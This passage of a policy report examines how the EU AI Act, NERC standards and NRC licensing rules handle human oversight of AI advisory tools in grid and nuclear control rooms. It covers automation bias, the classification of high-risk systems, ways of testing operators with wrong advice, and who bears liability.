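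Utilities could also use twice-yearly reports to test the warning about dependency directly. Grid companies already depend on many programs, including the state estimator, and this is acceptable as long as they can cope without them. For each important AI tool, a utility could report when its staff last did the work with the tool switched off, how long it took and how well they did. Comparing the reports would show whether staff were getting worse at the work.

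## What laws and industry guidance require of the human overseer

The European Union has written duties for human oversight of AI into law, while New York's regulator has asked utilities which AI tools they use. In North America, the main rules for grid and nuclear operators are older than today's AI tools and apply whether or not an operator uses one. A company can satisfy most of these rules by showing that a qualified person was in charge, and few of them require evidence that this person catches a tool's mistakes.

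### The duties in Article 14

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A grid company that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

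Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what human overseers must be able to do. Most of these requirements are easy to document, but showing that they work would require a test with operators.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What an inspector can easily check | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Manuals and training records | Operators notice a fault in the tool during a simulator session |
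| Stay aware of automation bias | A warning in the manual or on the screen | Operators accept less wrong advice without rejecting more good advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations on the display | Operators can state what a plan would do and which checks it leaves out |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override function and written authority to use it | Operators reject wrong advice in time |
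| Stop the system safely | A stop button | Operators stop it in a drill without asking permission |

A plant covered by the Act could have a working stop button and still fall short on the authority that Article 26 requires if its operators felt they needed permission to press it, as operators at Yokkaichi did.

The EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Providers must test a high-risk system against metrics chosen beforehand to ensure that it meets the Act's other requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. A regulator could therefore argue that a provider has to test the oversight as well as the software, but the Act does not describe such a test. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second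 reviewer for a switching plan, even one that could affect a whole region.

### Whether an advisory tool is high-risk

An AI system in the energy sector is high-risk if its provider intends it as a "safety component" in managing or operating the supply of electricity, gas or heating. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, adds that the company using the system must be a "critical entity", a status that governments give to companies providing essential services. The same tool can therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. Companies do not have to tell suppliers that they have this status, but they can ask for a compliant product when they buy.

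Refineries and chemical plants are not on this list. An AI system there can still count as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, but the EU has removed most of the Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules, to apply from August 2028.

In July 2026 the EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old definition risked classing too many systems as high-risk. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience do not qualify. However, the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still includes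 any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

This definition is hard to apply to a tool that recommends switching plans. Its provider could accurately describe it as a way to spend less on redispatch, which sounds like optimisation, or as a way to prevent overloads, which sounds like safety. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider makes the first assessment and national authorities supervise it. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes a high-risk use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

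The Commission's examples for the power grid, in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, pull in different directions:

| AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage so that the operator can switch loads | Not high-risk |
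| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision | Not high-risk |

The first two systems could be the same program. The Commission argues that the third should be exempt because it does not act by itself and "only enriches the decision-making options" in the control room. It adds that a false warning creates no outage. The warning alone does not, but an operator who believes it might switch loads needlessly. The argument also ignores missed warnings, which were how the alarm software caused harm in Ohio in 2003.

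The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the draft guidelines, a tool can be classified as high-risk even if a human is involved, because only its intended purpose counts. But in the outage example, the Commission relies partly on the operator's role to conclude that the tool has no direct safety function. The operator's role therefore helps exempt the tool from the rules meant to ensure that the operator can oversee it.

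On this reading, many advisory tools for day-ahead planning would probably fall outside Article 14. The case for exempting emergency tools is weaker, since an operator with 5 minutes to relieve an overloaded line may have no safe alternative if the advice is wrong. The Commission's guidance would be clearer if it considered how much time the operator has and whether an independent check exists.

### A later start

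The oversight duties for high-risk energy systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

Tools already in use may stay exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system placed on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. GridOptions was in TenneT's control room well before the December 2027 deadline. Even if it counted as high-risk, it might have to comply only if a later update substantially modified it, or if a state-owned grid company is a public authority.

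Providers and deployers of any AI tool, high-risk or not, must already support the AI literacy of staff who work with it. The original Act required them to make their best efforts to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Since July, they have had to take measures to support its development, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course could meet this duty even if operators caught no more errors afterwards.

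### How to prove that operators are aware of their bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the most detailed legal criticism of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. They believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but does not explain how to show that a provider has done so.

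The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can improve the display and the instructions, but the deployer determines how tired, busy and well trained the operators are. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty because the competence and training it requires make sense only in light of Article 14. Their reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

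Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers cannot meet their duty on automation bias just by adding a paragraph about it to the manual, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective. They also doubt that awareness is the right target. A lighter workload might reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and an operator who knows about automation bias can still miss a wrong diagnosis during an alarm flood.

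Proving a violation would be difficult. A single bad decision does not establish bias, and re-creating the situation as an experiment would provide better evidence but would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what information overseers received and when they approved decisions. If a log showed an operator approving 40 complex switching plans in two minutes, an expert could safely conclude that nobody had checked them, but slower approvals would not prove that the plans had been checked.

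A court also needs to know what the right decision was. In the paper's hiring example, people may disagree about what is fair even when they have all the figures. The right decision is easier to establish in control rooms, where a simulation or an inspection can often identify it, although some choices between safe plans will remain a matter of judgement.

Harmonised standards could supply the missing test. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the standard for oversight should refer to the current state of research, so that companies must keep up with it. It could include a checklist of causes and remedies. They consider an experiment on each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but expect little support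 for requiring one everywhere.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and, by October 2026, had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. A draft on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service, and not specific to any sector. A general standard can require a provider to test oversight, but someone who knows control rooms still has to decide which errors to include in the test and how much time to allow.

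Such a test need not be very expensive for a grid company. If 24 operators each judged 20 recommendations, 4 of them wrong, during their normal simulator training, the company would collect 96 judgments of wrong recommendations and 384 of right ones. If operators caught 60 percent of the errors and rejected 4 percent of the good advice, the margins of error would be about 10 and 2 percentage points, respectively. Even with the usual limits of simulator tests, these results would be far better evidence than a signed training record.

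The standard would have to set limits for both rates, not only for missed errors.

### Certified operators on the North American grid

North American grid rules are written around the operator's job rather than the AI system. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024) describes NERC's standards as mandatory and enforceable, with federal approval in the United States. One standard, PER-003, requires companies to staff the main real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. Another, TOP-001, requires a transmission operator, the company responsible for running part of the grid, to act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing instructions to others. Those who receive instructions must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

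These rules give the control room clear authority. The Spanish operators who seemed unsure whether they could depart from the merit order may have lacked it. Under the rules, a software recommendation has no force until an operator adopts it, but if the operator then issues it as an instruction, other companies generally have to obey. A mistake that the operator misses can therefore spread to control rooms that never saw the original recommendation.

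The certificate shows that its holder has passed an exam on running the grid, and operators can renew it through continuing education without retaking the exam. It does not show how well they judge a particular AI tool. The training standard, PER-005, comes closer to covering this because it requires companies to list their real-time reliability tasks and verify that operators can perform them. If a company listed "review the tool's switching plans" as a task, it would have to verify that operators could do it. But the company chooses the check and could pass anyone who found the right buttons on the dashboard, which is roughly what the task success score in TenneT's user test measured.

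In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. Unlike the reliability standards, the white paper is not enforceable, so it cannot by itself require a company to test its operators with wrong advice.

In its comments earlier that year, NERC welcomed AI mainly as a way to cope with a more complex grid and a shortage of skilled staff. It suggested that AI tools would let "operators with less experience" do the work of more senior ones. This could help on ordinary days, but it removes some of the knowledge that makes oversight useful. Less experienced staff may also rely more on the AI's advice, as in the pathology experiment. A company that staffs its control room this way has even more reason to measure how many errors its operators catch.

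NERC is also considering using AI in its own inspections. More than 1,800 organisations keep evidence of compliance with over 100 standards, and software could review this evidence and flag possible violations for staff. The inspectors would face the same problem with unflagged cases as the outage reviewers in California.

### Licensed operators in nuclear plants

US nuclear rules are stricter about who may act. Only people with an NRC licence, or trainees under their supervision, may handle a reactor's controls, and a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. An advisory tool fits these rules because the operator still takes the action. In an emergency, a senior operator may approve a reasonable departure from the plant's licence conditions if it is needed immediately to protect the public and no adequate action within those conditions is apparent. An operator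 with that authority can certainly refuse a computer's recommendation.

Nuclear licensing also comes closest to testing whether people catch errors. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, and licensed operators must pass an operating test every year to keep their qualification. Simulator scenarios routinely include failed instruments, so operators have to notice when a reading cannot be right. Examiners could also include an advisory tool that recommends a wrong procedure. Until they do, a pass shows that an operator can handle a faulty gauge, which may be easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

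Part 53 is the NRC's newer framework for advanced reactors. Under the version the agency proposed in 2024, companies would justify their staffing with an analysis of the work instead of following a fixed table. If a reactor needed no human action to keep the consequences of an accident within limits, its operators could work under a general licence. The company would train and examine them under an approved programme, instead of the NRC licensing each one.

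This is reasonable if the reactor can stay safe without operator action, because a missed error then does less harm and operators have time to get help. But that depends on whether the safety analysis is right about what the plant can do alone. The proposal would also leave more of the testing to the company, so the NRC would need to check the exams closely, including whether they cover bad advice from software.

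### Who answers for the decision

The AI Act places its duties on companies. A provider or deployer that breaches its oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. An employee who approves a bad recommendation faces no fine under these provisions. NERC's penalties also fall mainly on the companies subject to its standards. Nuclear reactor operators face more personal risk because the NRC can suspend or revoke their individual licences.

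The EU's new product liability rules, which govern compensation for harm caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If a defective tool contributes to an injury, its maker cannot reduce what it owes the victim because an operator approved the advice. The rules cover harm to individuals, so a factory that loses a day's production in a blackout would have to rely on its contracts or on national law. If an operator needlessly rejects good advice, that does not show the tool is defective, and the grid company or its customers would usually bear the cost.

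Operators probably worry more about their employer than about any of these laws. If following wrong advice does nine times as much harm as overriding good advice, an operator should reject any recommendation with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. But if the company blames operators equally for both mistakes, operators protect themselves best by following any advice that is more likely right than wrong. An operator who sees a 30 percent chance of error would then follow the advice, even though the expected harm is nearly four times as high as from rejecting it.

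An operator who overrides the tool may be blamed more than one who follows it, because they have to defend the decision alone rather than share responsibility with the tool's supplier and the managers who bought it. After an accident, a log entry showing that the operator rejected the recommended action looks bad, whatever the reasons.

Article 14 could also lead operators to rely too little on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it warns against relying too much on AI but not against relying too little. A provider who wants to avoid a fine therefore has reason to design a tool that encourages people to doubt it, and the deployer would bear the losses when its operators rejected good advice. An employer that punished operators only for accepting wrong advice would also encourage them to doubt the tool.

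Companies can weaken both pressures by judging each decision on what the operator knew at the time and by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones. If managers review only the rejected ones, operators will learn that agreeing with the tool is the easiest way to avoid questions.
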